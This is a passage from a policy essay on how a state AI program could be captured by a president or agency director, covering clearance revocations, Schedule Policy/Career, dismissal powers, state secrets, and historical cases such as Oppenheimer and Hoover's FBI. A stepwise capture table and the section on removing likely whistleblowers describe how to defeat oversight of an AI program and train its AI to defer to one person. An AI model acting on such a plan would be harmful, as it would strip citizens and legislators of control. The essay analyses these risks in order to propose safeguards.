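In the first two rows, private ownership clearly protects better against a president, but not against a company chief, who could rewrite the model's rules for himself. It is unclear how long this advantage will last. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Agencies could treat a model's refusal of certain orders as such a limit. Small Wars Journal reports that contracts must also prohibit vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems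 without federal approval.

The military has legitimate reasons for these rules, since a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would put soldiers at risk. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also calls for AI that is "steerable, controllable" and keeps accountability within the constitutional chain of command. But this relies on commanders to answer for how they use AI, and a commander can check the president only if machines won't carry out the orders he refuses.

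Congress could write the most important rules into law, so that neither a company chief nor a president could change them alone. It could require military AI to refuse orders to obstruct the legislature or the courts, and have testers outside the executive branch verify that it refuses. The new command is an obvious opportunity to do this, because creating a full combatant command requires legislation and the Pentagon intends to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary still "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo that Vincent obtained.

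## How security clearances and civil service rules could be used to capture a state AI program

A law that makes military AI refuse certain orders is of little use unless someone checks that the AI does refuse them. In a secret state program, the people who check need security clearances, which the executive branch can revoke. That gives a president or a director an easy way to begin capturing the program, or taking it over from within so that it serves one person or faction. Either can remove the engineers who would object and the auditors who would report the abuse before giving an order that anyone would recognize as illegal.

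### How officials grant and withdraw clearances

President Clinton set the basic rules in Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (August 1995). An employee may see classified information only if an agency finds them eligible after a background investigation and decides that they need it for their work, a condition called "need to know". Agencies must resolve doubts in favour of national security, which usually means against the employee.

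Someone who loses eligibility for access to classified information gets written reasons, can hire a lawyer and can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the agency head appoints the panel, can decide the appeal personally, and can skip any of these steps by certifying that the step would damage national security. A statute printed in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012) similarly lets an agency head bypass an employee's right to respond, though the agency head must then report to Congress. A manager can avoid the whole procedure by deciding that an employee no longer needs to know the information.

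Appeals of clearance decisions seldom succeed. In fiscal 1995, Defense Department employees won 20 of 135 appeals against denials and 47 of 228 against revocations, according to Government Executive's *Access Denied* (1997). These figures are old, and the department may have been right in most of the cases it won.

Courts rarely examine whether a clearance decision was justified. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base because the Navy denied him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but not whether it had good reason to deny the clearance. Since almost every job in a secret AI program would require a clearance, an agency could use a clearance decision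 to dismiss someone whom civil service law would otherwise protect.

*Egan* is narrower than its reputation. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, although officials now cite it for almost unchecked presidential power. The justices left room for Congress to set different rules. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims, but that ruling has helped few people in practice. The Yale Law Journal essay *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* reports that the D.C. Circuit, one of the most important courts for these disputes, has never heard a challenge to the merits of an individual decision, though several of its judges seem open to reconsidering the doctrine.

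### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway, and Oppenheimer made powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953.

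That December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of its charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives, which the government had known about for years, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. He chose to fight the charges in a closed hearing from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Unlike the commission's lawyer, his lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.

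The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. On June 29, the day before his consulting contract and clearance would have expired, the commission agreed, four to one. It said it was relying on his associations and defects of character, not on his advice about the bomb.

The security case against J. Robert Oppenheimer had some substance, which made the process more useful to his opponents. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. Almost anyone with a long career has something in their file that would justify a doubt, so an official who dislikes a scientist's advice can usually find a lawful reason to reopen the file. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer in December 2022,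 68 years later, citing a flawed process.

### Clearances and dismissals since January 2025

President Trump has withdrawn clearances much more openly. On his first day back in office he revoked the clearances of about fifty former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the story of Hunter Biden's laptop. In March 2025 he named more than a dozen other people, including his two most recent Democratic opponents and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In August his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI.

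Some of the measures also affected the colleagues of the people they targeted. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to withdraw the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the 2020 election as the government's head of cybersecurity. He also ordered them to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. Trump also issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders threatened the firms' clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts.

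Four of the firms sued, and by the end of June 2025 district judges had ruled for all four. The government appealed. Nine other firms made deals with the White House, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. Zaid also won an order in December 2025 that stopped the government from applying the March memorandum to him, but it left agencies free to revoke his clearance through the normal process. A court can therefore stop a president who announces a list of enemies, but it would have much more trouble stopping an agency that acted against the same people one at a time and kept its reasons classified.

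The administration has also removed people whose job was to oversee or advise. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. In April 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the National Security Agency, General Timothy Haugh, after the activist Laura Loomer had questioned Haugh's loyalty.

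Presidents can lawfully replace generals, and an official may lose a post for reasons other than refusing to do something improper. But a state AI program would have counterparts to all these posts, since it would need auditors, lawyers and a director of security.

### The new schedule for policy staff

Most career civil servants can appeal a dismissal. On June 3, 2026, Trump removed that protection from about 8,000 of them by moving their posts into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions across 54 agencies, with more in the Defense Department than in any other. About 97 percent are at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. The list includes managers, lawyers and budget analysts, but also some scientists, such as epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and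 Prevention.

The government originally expected to move about 50,000 people to Schedule F. Bednar suspects that it started with senior managers because they best fit the wording of the statute, and that it will add others if it wins in court. The staff it has moved cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Their own agency, rather than the independent Office of Special Counsel, will also review their whistleblower complaints, according to a Government Executive report relayed in *Trump moves senior career officials to Schedule F without civil service protections* (Chaedrol, 2026). An engineer in Schedule F who reported the head of an AI project would therefore have to seek protection from the agency running the project.

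Outsiders have struggled to work out exactly who lost protection. In July, more than fifty Democratic lawmakers demanded more information (Wagner 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*).

The lawsuits have moved slowly. The Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, sued on February 6, 2025. More than twenty months later, the two sides were still arguing over whether the court could hear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. Much of that delay came from waiting to see which employees the government would move. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, dropped a separate suit in November 2025 to join one in Maryland, according to the Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government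 Employees v. Trump*.

AFGE (2026) lists two more disputes over who gets to work for the government. On September 11 a judge blocked an essay question that asked job applicants how they would advance one of the president's executive orders, and the government has replaced it. In August AFGE and three other unions challenged a rule that lets the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and hear their appeals itself. That case was still at an early stage in the autumn.

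### The Supreme Court on the president's power to dismiss

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had supported the independence of many federal commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will.

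On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. A newly created AI board could hardly claim a similar history.

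A president could probably dismiss any member of Hastings-Woodhouse's civilian safety board who voted against him, because the board's decisions would bind a federal program.

*Slaughter* did not settle what happens to officials below the heads of agencies. The administration has been dismissing some of them on the theory that Article II of the Constitution overrides civil service law. In June, Wagner reported that every judge of the Federal Circuit would consider a challenge to such dismissals (*In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). In October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the theory, warning that it would upset the balance of the constitutional system (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). On December 4, Wagner reported that another judge had let an immigration judge's challenge go ahead (*Judge allows challenge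 to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

Intelligence officers have also had some success in court. In July a divided appeals court ordered the CIA to allow appeals by officers it had fired for working on diversity programs, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that the government has asked the full court to reconsider. If the government's theory eventually wins, a president could remove everyone he distrusts from an AI project without creating a new civil service schedule or questioning anyone's clearance.

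### What purges abroad have done

Turkey shows how far a government can go in purging public employees. On July 15, 2016, part of the army attempted a coup that killed about 250 people. The next day the authorities suspended 2,745 judges, so quickly that a European Union commissioner said the government seemed to have prepared the lists beforehand. The government then dismissed about 125,000 public employees under emergency decrees, many of them simply by printing their names in an annex. A review commission had reinstated only about 18,000 people by early 2023.

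Nothing in the United States since 2025 comes close to that in scale, and Turkey's government was responding to a real attack. But in both countries leaders acted against named people without first examining each case, and left them to prove afterwards that they should have kept their positions.

Poland is a closer comparison to the new American schedule. In its first months in office, in 2015 and 2016, the Law and Justice party abolished open competition for about 1,600 senior civil service posts and let the existing managers' contracts lapse unless the government chose to keep them on. A 2010 Hungarian law let the government dismiss civil servants without giving a reason, but the Constitutional Court struck it down the following year. Voters later removed both governments, so control of the civil service did not keep either in power indefinitely.

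Politicized agencies also tend to work less well. The political scientist David Lewis found that the George W. Bush administration gave lower grades to federal programs run by political appointees than to those run by career managers. In Brazil, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco found that when a new party narrowly won a town's mayoral election, more school staff lost their posts and pupils' test scores fell. These studies measure the quality of services and not the risk of coups, but they suggest that a ruler who chooses staff for loyalty loses some competence. Egorov and Sonin analyse this trade-off in "Dictators and Their Viziers".

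Replacing experts with loyalists makes an agency less competent, and this has been a modest protection against capture because an incompetent agency is a poor tool for seizing power. AI would weaken that protection, since a director could replace his best researchers with less capable loyalists and rely on the project's own AI to do the difficult work.

### How a capture could proceed

Suppose Congress has created a central project as an ordinary federal agency, and a president wants personal control of its AI. He could proceed roughly as follows.

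| Step | Is it lawful today? | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| He appoints a loyal director | Yes | The Senate, if the law requires its consent |
| He moves the project's managers and lawyers into Schedule Policy/Career | Yes, unless the courts strike the schedule down | Judges, or Congress by changing the law |
| He dismisses the inspector general | Yes, with 30 days' notice and reasons | Probably nobody, though Congress gets a warning |
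| The director suspends the clearances of researchers who object | Yes if the real reason is security, probably not if it is to punish speech | An appeals panel that the director appoints, or a judge willing to hear a constitutional claim |
| The director gives their work to AI systems | Yes | Congress, through the budget or a rule on minimum staffing |
| The director trains the AI to accept the president's reading of the law as final | Unclear | Remaining staff who refuse or report it |
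| The president uses the AI against the legislature or his opponents | No | Courts, soldiers and anyone who can still switch it off |

An existing rule makes the sixth step more plausible. An executive order of February 2025 forbids executive branch employees to advance a legal position that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. A director could say that he was only applying the same rule to AI systems. An AI trained this way would follow the law in every ordinary test, but it would accept the president's claim that an order was lawful as final.

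The first five steps might take a few months, and each has an innocent explanation. New directors bring in their own people, and some objectors are security risks. By the time the president takes the sixth step, the only one that is clearly illegal, most of the people who could have recognized it have gone.

Whom the director removes also matters a great deal. Suppose forty people could spot a change in the AI's loyalties. Thirty are outspoken and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, while ten are cautious and each has a 2 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 97 percent. Removing thirty people at random would lower that to a little under 60 percent, while removing the thirty outspoken people would lower it to 18 percent. Clearance files and records of internal dissent would help the director identify the outspoken people,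 and AI could read all of these documents.

A director like the fictional Nathan Reeves could do much of this for himself, since an agency head controls his own staff's clearances. The president could stop Reeves by dismissing him, but only if someone with access told the president what was happening.

### The case for a responsive bureaucracy

Supporters of the recent changes defend them on democratic grounds. Voters elect a president to carry out a program, and he can do so only through officials who follow his instructions. If officials can obstruct him without losing their jobs, the country is governed by people whom nobody elected and nobody can remove. The White House's order of June 3, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, calls the power to remove senior staff for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected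 President". Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly in *Slaughter* that officials answer to the president only if he can remove them, and that he in turn answers to the people (quoted in Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

They also complain, reasonably, that federal employees are hard to fire. According to the White House, barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could do so for seriously poor performance. The order says that agencies will still fill the reclassified posts on merit, and it covers well under 1 percent of the federal workforce. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) stresses that the Court gave the removal power to presidents of any party.

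An unaccountable career official can be dangerous in his own right. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years under eight presidents, kept files on politicians and had his agents bug Martin Luther King Jr. An equally secure director of a state AI project would be much more dangerous, because he would have exclusive access to the best AI in the country. Being able to dismiss the director quickly is one of the better safeguards against his abusing that access.

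Job protection can also keep loyalists in place after voters have rejected the leaders they serve. Viktor Orbán's party gave nine-year terms to important officials such as the chief prosecutor, which is part of why his changes are hard to undo. An American president who inherited a captured AI project would want to remove such loyalists at once, but job protection could prevent this.

These are strong arguments for letting a president dismiss the people who set policy and run the project, but much weaker ones for letting him dismiss auditors and inspectors, whose purpose is to report things he may not want to hear. The arguments also assume that voters can punish a president who misuses his power, but in a secret program voters would depend on those same auditors to learn of the misuse.

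### How this compares with a company

On paper, AI company employees have less protection than civil servants, because American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. Companies can also discourage criticism in other ways. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company.

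But people who leave a company can keep working in the field. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* soon after OpenAI fired him. California, where most frontier developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A dismissed researcher can therefore take her expertise to a rival that would gladly expose her former employer.

A researcher who lost her place in a central project would have no rival project to join, and might go to prison for describing what she had seen. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton after he lost his clearance, but no private institute could offer frontier AI research if the government had banned it outside the state project. Splitting the project into several state laboratories would not help her much, because agencies generally accept one another's clearance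 decisions, and one revocation could shut her out of all of them.

The clearance system also reaches private AI companies to some extent, because their staff need clearances to work on classified contracts. The order against SentinelOne's employees suggests how a president could put pressure on a developer that employed his critics. Still, the company could move staff who lost their clearances to civilian work, where they would keep their jobs and probably much of their access to its models.

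A government could also hire a contractor to run a state project, as the US government does at Los Alamos. The researchers would not be civil servants, so neither the new schedule nor a theory about Article II would affect them directly. But they would still need clearances, so the government would keep its most effective way of removing them.

### Protections and their limits

Congress could start by letting the project's staff appeal the loss of a clearance to a judge or an independent panel within a few weeks, since the Court in *Egan* left it free to provide for review. The judge or panel would need the power to examine the real reason for the decision. The agency would still need to suspend access immediately, because otherwise a spy could keep stealing secrets during the appeal. Judges might also keep deferring to the agency, and a president would probably argue that the Constitution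 gives him the final say.

A simpler measure would be automatic notice to Congress. Agency heads must already report to Congress when they use the statute to bypass an employee's right to respond. Congress could extend this duty to every suspension, reassignment or loss of need-to-know inside the AI project. If six members of the safety staff lost access in one month, the intelligence committees would at least know whom to question. This helps only if committee members want to investigate, and members of the president's party may not want to.

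Boards could still constrain the project after *Slaughter*, but in a different form. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum and a supermajority vote. For example, Congress could require four of five confirmed members to agree before the project trained or deployed a major model. The president could quickly dismiss all five, but nobody could then approve another model until the Senate had confirmed at least four replacements. The drawback is delay, which a president could call intolerable in a race with China. The rule would also not restrict models the board had already approved, so each approval would need to expire after a fixed period.

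Auditors could work for Congress instead of the president. The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), serves a fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove him. A president could not dismiss GAO auditors, but he could refuse them access to the project and force them to go to court. Congress could discourage this by making the project's funding conditional on access.

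These measures will become less valuable as AI takes over the work, because they protect people in their posts. If AI does nearly all the research and twelve people supervise it, a president has only twelve people to replace. Congress would therefore also need to set a minimum number of people who understand the models and review each training run, and to keep some of them outside the director's control.

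## Which outside checks still reach a secret state program

Protecting the people inside an AI program helps only if someone outside can act on what they report. A president who misuses AI openly has to deal with judges, legislators, journalists and voters. If the program is secret, they may not know about the misuse.

### What courts can stop

The best evidence that courts can restrain a president who takes over an industry is the 1952 steel seizure case. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and on April 8 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* recounts that Truman cited no specific statute and conceded that Congress could overrule him, though Congress did nothing. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against him. Truman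 returned the mills within minutes, according to The Delaware Gazette.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that only Congress could authorize such a seizure. Lawyers now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson knew the temptation at first hand, because as attorney general in 1941 he had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

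1. Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him faces a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory.
3. Congress has opposed the action. The president can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

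Truman's seizure fell into the third category because Congress had set out other ways for the government to obtain steel, and in 1947 it had refused to let presidents seize plants to settle strikes.

A president who seized an AI company without a statute would fall in the second or third category, depending on how judges interpreted Congress's decision to let his requisition power lapse. But if Congress passed a law creating a state AI project, his actions under it would fall in the first category. Nationalizing by statute would remove the argument that defeated Truman, unless Congress wrote limits into the law. A president who broke a clear ban on using the project's AI against his opponents would fall in the third category.

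The victims of a secret program may also never learn what was done to them, whereas the steel companies knew at once what Truman had done. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, five to four, because the challengers could not show that the government was intercepting their conversations. A defendant who suspects that AI singled him out for his politics has a similar problem. Under a 1996 ruling, a judge will order prosecutors to hand over their records only if the defendant already has some evidence that they spared comparable people.

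### Deference in emergencies

Presidents usually ask for the most deference in a crisis. Jackson thought the framers of the Constitution had left out general emergency powers because they knew that emergencies offer "a ready pretext for usurpation". His main example was Germany's Weimar Republic, whose president could suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights for good. Britain also gave its ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

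American law does not meet that standard very well. A president can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval, but if he vetoes a resolution to end it, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.

Courts have sometimes accepted a president's account of an emergency, with terrible results. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast because it trusted the army's judgement of the danger. A judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because government lawyers had withheld intelligence that contradicted the army. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court found that no emergency law authorized the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, but upheld the suspension because Congress seemed to accept broad executive action in such cases.

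The Court was much less deferential in February 2026, when it ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let President Trump impose tariffs. But lower courts had paused their own rulings against him, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Trump had announced the first of these tariffs a year before the Supreme Court's ruling. The government can refund a tariff, but if a court ruled against a seizure of power a year after it happened, there might be nobody willing to enforce the ruling.

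### State secrets

If someone harmed by a secret program does get into court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces the modern doctrine to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when an Air Force plane crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. It required only a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. Once a judge accepts that danger, the privilege holds no matter how much a litigant needs the evidence.

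Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. The families argued that it contained nothing about secret equipment and that the government had deceived the Court. Judges declined to reopen the case, partly because one of them thought the report might still have revealed something about Air Force engineering.

The privilege can also stop a contractor from holding the government to an agreement. In a 2011 dispute over a stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because the contractor could not present its defence without revealing secrets. A company running a state AI project could face the same obstacle if it claimed that officials had broken limits in its contract. The government has already used the privilege to end a copyright and patent suit over software that identifies objects, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case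 By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

In 2022 the US Supreme Court refused to let Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had tortured, question two of the agency's contractors, even about facts that seemed to be public already. *The Chamber of Secrets* (Murphy 2025) concludes that judges now accept the executive's claims of state secrets privilege without further review and usually dismiss the case, which is probably an overstatement. Elsea and Liu find that judges must still evaluate the claim themselves and tend to look harder when a litigant badly needs the evidence. Members of Congress introduced several bills between 2008 and 2016 to make that review more thorough, and Murphy wants Congress to take up the idea again. In a case about AI, a judge who read the secret file would still need independent experts to explain a model's training records.

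A special court with access to secrets could avoid some of these problems. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already reviews surveillance behind closed doors, and it finds violations. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that a recent opinion revealed continuing violations by the FBI, which searches through messages collected without a warrant to find those of Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* reports that the statute behind this surveillance expired on June 12, but that the surveillance could continue under the court's existing authorization.

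The public still could not read the opinion. The administration missed a legal deadline in September to declassify it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*), and EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain it on November 24. Goitein (2026) told Congress that in too many cases the court hears only from the government. A similar court for AI would at least put the program before a judge, but it would need its own technical staff and a lawyer to argue against the agency.

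### How the Manhattan Project stayed secret

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost roughly $2 billion, which officials hid in the army's budget. Harry Truman nearly discovered it as a senator, when he led a committee that investigated waste in war production. In June 1943 Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop inquiring about a plant in Washington State, and Truman agreed. A few congressional leaders learned about the bomb in 1944 because the project needed more money, but Truman learned almost nothing as vice president. He got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president and years after Soviet intelligence learned of the project.

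Journalists and voters didn't act as a check on the Manhattan Project either. The wartime censorship office asked editors not to mention atomic energy, and most complied. In November 1944 Americans re-elected Roosevelt without knowing that his government was building an atomic bomb.

There were good wartime reasons for this secrecy, and nobody used it to seize power. But it shows that the executive can hide an enormous program from most of Congress if a few leaders agree not to ask questions.

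An AI project would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, because it would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Katzke and Futerman think its scale would probably make secrecy from rival states impossible. But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what a model can do or whose instructions it follows. If the core team had only a few hundred researchers, as *Situational Awareness* envisages, far fewer people would know those things than worked on the Manhattan Project, although only a minority of those workers knew what they were building.

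Newspapers have more legal protection than they did in 1944. In 1971 the Supreme Court let them publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the government prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked them, until a judge dismissed the charges because of official misconduct. Reporters without a leaker have to rely on freedom-of-information requests, which agencies can resist for a very long time. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA* describes a ruling that let the National Security Agency withhold a report almost sixty years old.

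### How Hoover's FBI escaped control

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI until he died in 1972, and for much of that time neither presidents nor Congress really controlled what it did, though he never attempted a coup.

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran covert operations, known as COINTELPRO, against Communists, civil rights leaders, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and provoked rival groups into fighting each other. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. a tape from hidden microphones and a letter that he took as encouragement to kill himself. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told his superiors very little about these operations.

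Presidents could legally dismiss FBI director J. Edgar Hoover but found it risky, partly because they knew or suspected that he kept files on politicians. In 1971 President Nixon wanted Hoover to retire, but worried that Hoover might bring him down too. Presidents also benefited from keeping him, since several of them asked the FBI for information about their political opponents, but any illegal favour the agency did for a president gave it evidence against him.

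COINTELPRO became public because of a burglary. In March 1971 eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and posted the files they stole to newspapers and members of Congress. One page contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and a television reporter, Carl Stern, sued successfully to find out what it meant. The Senate set up the Church Committee only in 1975, after J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had died. The committee found that the FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people for detention in a national emergency. The outside checks eventually worked, but they needed a crime, a free press and a court that would order the release of documents.

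Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees, the surveillance court and a ten-year limit on the FBI director's term. The committees can summon officials and cut budgets, but their members may be unable to use what they learn. After a briefing on a secret surveillance program in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders from both parties asked for the surveillance court's opinion to be released within 15 days, and the administration missed the deadline, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026). A committee overseeing secret AI would therefore need its own experts with security clearances and a willingness to withhold funding.

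### What AI would add to the guardian problem

A country needs armed forces and security agencies strong enough to protect it, but any body that strong may also be able to seize power. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this problem in *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996). Civilians want a military that can do anything they ask but does only what they authorize. Weakening it would leave the country exposed to its enemies, so civilians need another way to keep it obedient.

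In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver explains obedience partly by what the military expects to happen if it disobeys. In a simplified version, an agency disobeys when its gain is greater than *d* × *q* × *p*, where *d* is the chance that civilians discover the disobedience, *q* is the chance that they then punish it, and *p* is the severity of the punishment. Suppose the gain is 2, the severity is 10, and both chances are 50 percent. The expected punishment is 2.5, so the agency obeys. If politicians fear the agency's files and *q* falls to 20 percent, the expected punishment falls to 1 and the agency disobeys. Hoover reduced *d* through secrecy and *q* through his files.

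FBI director J. Edgar Hoover never had enough people to listen to everyone who interested him. Listening to one hour of conversation a day from each of the 26,000 people on his detention list would have taken 3,250 employees working eight-hour shifts. An agency with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to do that work and search the conversations for anything embarrassing. It could also compare leaked documents with access records to identify a journalist's source, and far fewer employees would know enough to leak.

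The agency might also control what the president knows. Presidents already depend on intelligence agencies for secret information, but they can ask several agencies and question the analysts. If one agency has much better AI than the others, its director could bias the advice the president receives without being detected, as Apex AI does to the council in the Project Fortress story. The agency could then steer decisions without a coup, while the president still gave the orders. Congress would face the same problem if the agency used its own AI to prepare answers to congressional questions.

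The director would still need AI that reliably served him, and a president who became suspicious could cut the agency's budget or send another agency to investigate.

### Whether companies are any more open

Supporters of state control can fairly reply that AI companies are secretive too. Freedom-of-information law does not apply to them, Congress has no standing committee that receives their secrets, and they can use their best models internally with little outside scrutiny. A state project would probably have to tell more officials what it was doing than a private company does now.

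Companies have weaker defences, though, once an outsider has a reason to investigate. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, made internal emails and testimony about the 2023 board crisis public. A judge can order a company to hand over trade secrets and limit who sees them, but cannot override a valid claim of state secrets. An employee who leaks a company's secrets may be fired or sued, but one who leaks the state's can go to prison for years under the Espionage Act.

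Because Anthropic could sue the Pentagon in open court, Judge Lin was able to reject what she called an "empty invocation of national security" (quoted in Ahmadi 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*).

Private ownership mostly loses this advantage when a company does classified work. The government can intervene in a lawsuit between private parties to claim the state secrets privilege, so a contractor's misconduct may become as hard to expose as an agency's. Private ownership of a secret military model may therefore add little openness beyond what the company's staff are willing to reveal.

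## Whether one AI program is easier to capture than several

A company doing secret government work may be almost as closed as an agency, but several companies build frontier AI, and a usurper who controls one still has to deal with the others. Whoever took over a single central project would control all of the country's frontier AI. However, having several projects gives usurpers more targets. Which arrangement is safer depends mostly on what someone could do with control of just one of several projects.

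### The arithmetic of capture

Suppose, for illustration, that over some period each project has a 10 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power. With one project, the risk is 10 percent.

If three independent projects each have a 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance that usurpers capture at least one is 27.1 percent (1 − 0.9³), and the chance that they capture at least two is 2.8 percent. Three projects are therefore much riskier than one if capturing a single project is enough to seize power, but much safer if the other two can stop a captured one. The 2.8 percent figure may overstate the risk in the second case, because different usurpers might capture the two projects and oppose each other.

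The other projects might stop a captured one only some of the time. The chance that usurpers capture exactly one is 24.3 percent. If a lone captured project succeeds with probability *s*, the total risk is 2.8 percent plus *s* × 24.3 percent, which is below 10 percent if *s* is below about 30 percent. In this example, dividing the work therefore lowers the risk if the other two projects would stop a captured rival at least about 70 percent of the time.

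Adding more projects can raise the risk of a seizure of power. If capturing any two projects is enough, regardless of the total, the risk rises to 8.1 percent with five projects and 11.4 percent with six.

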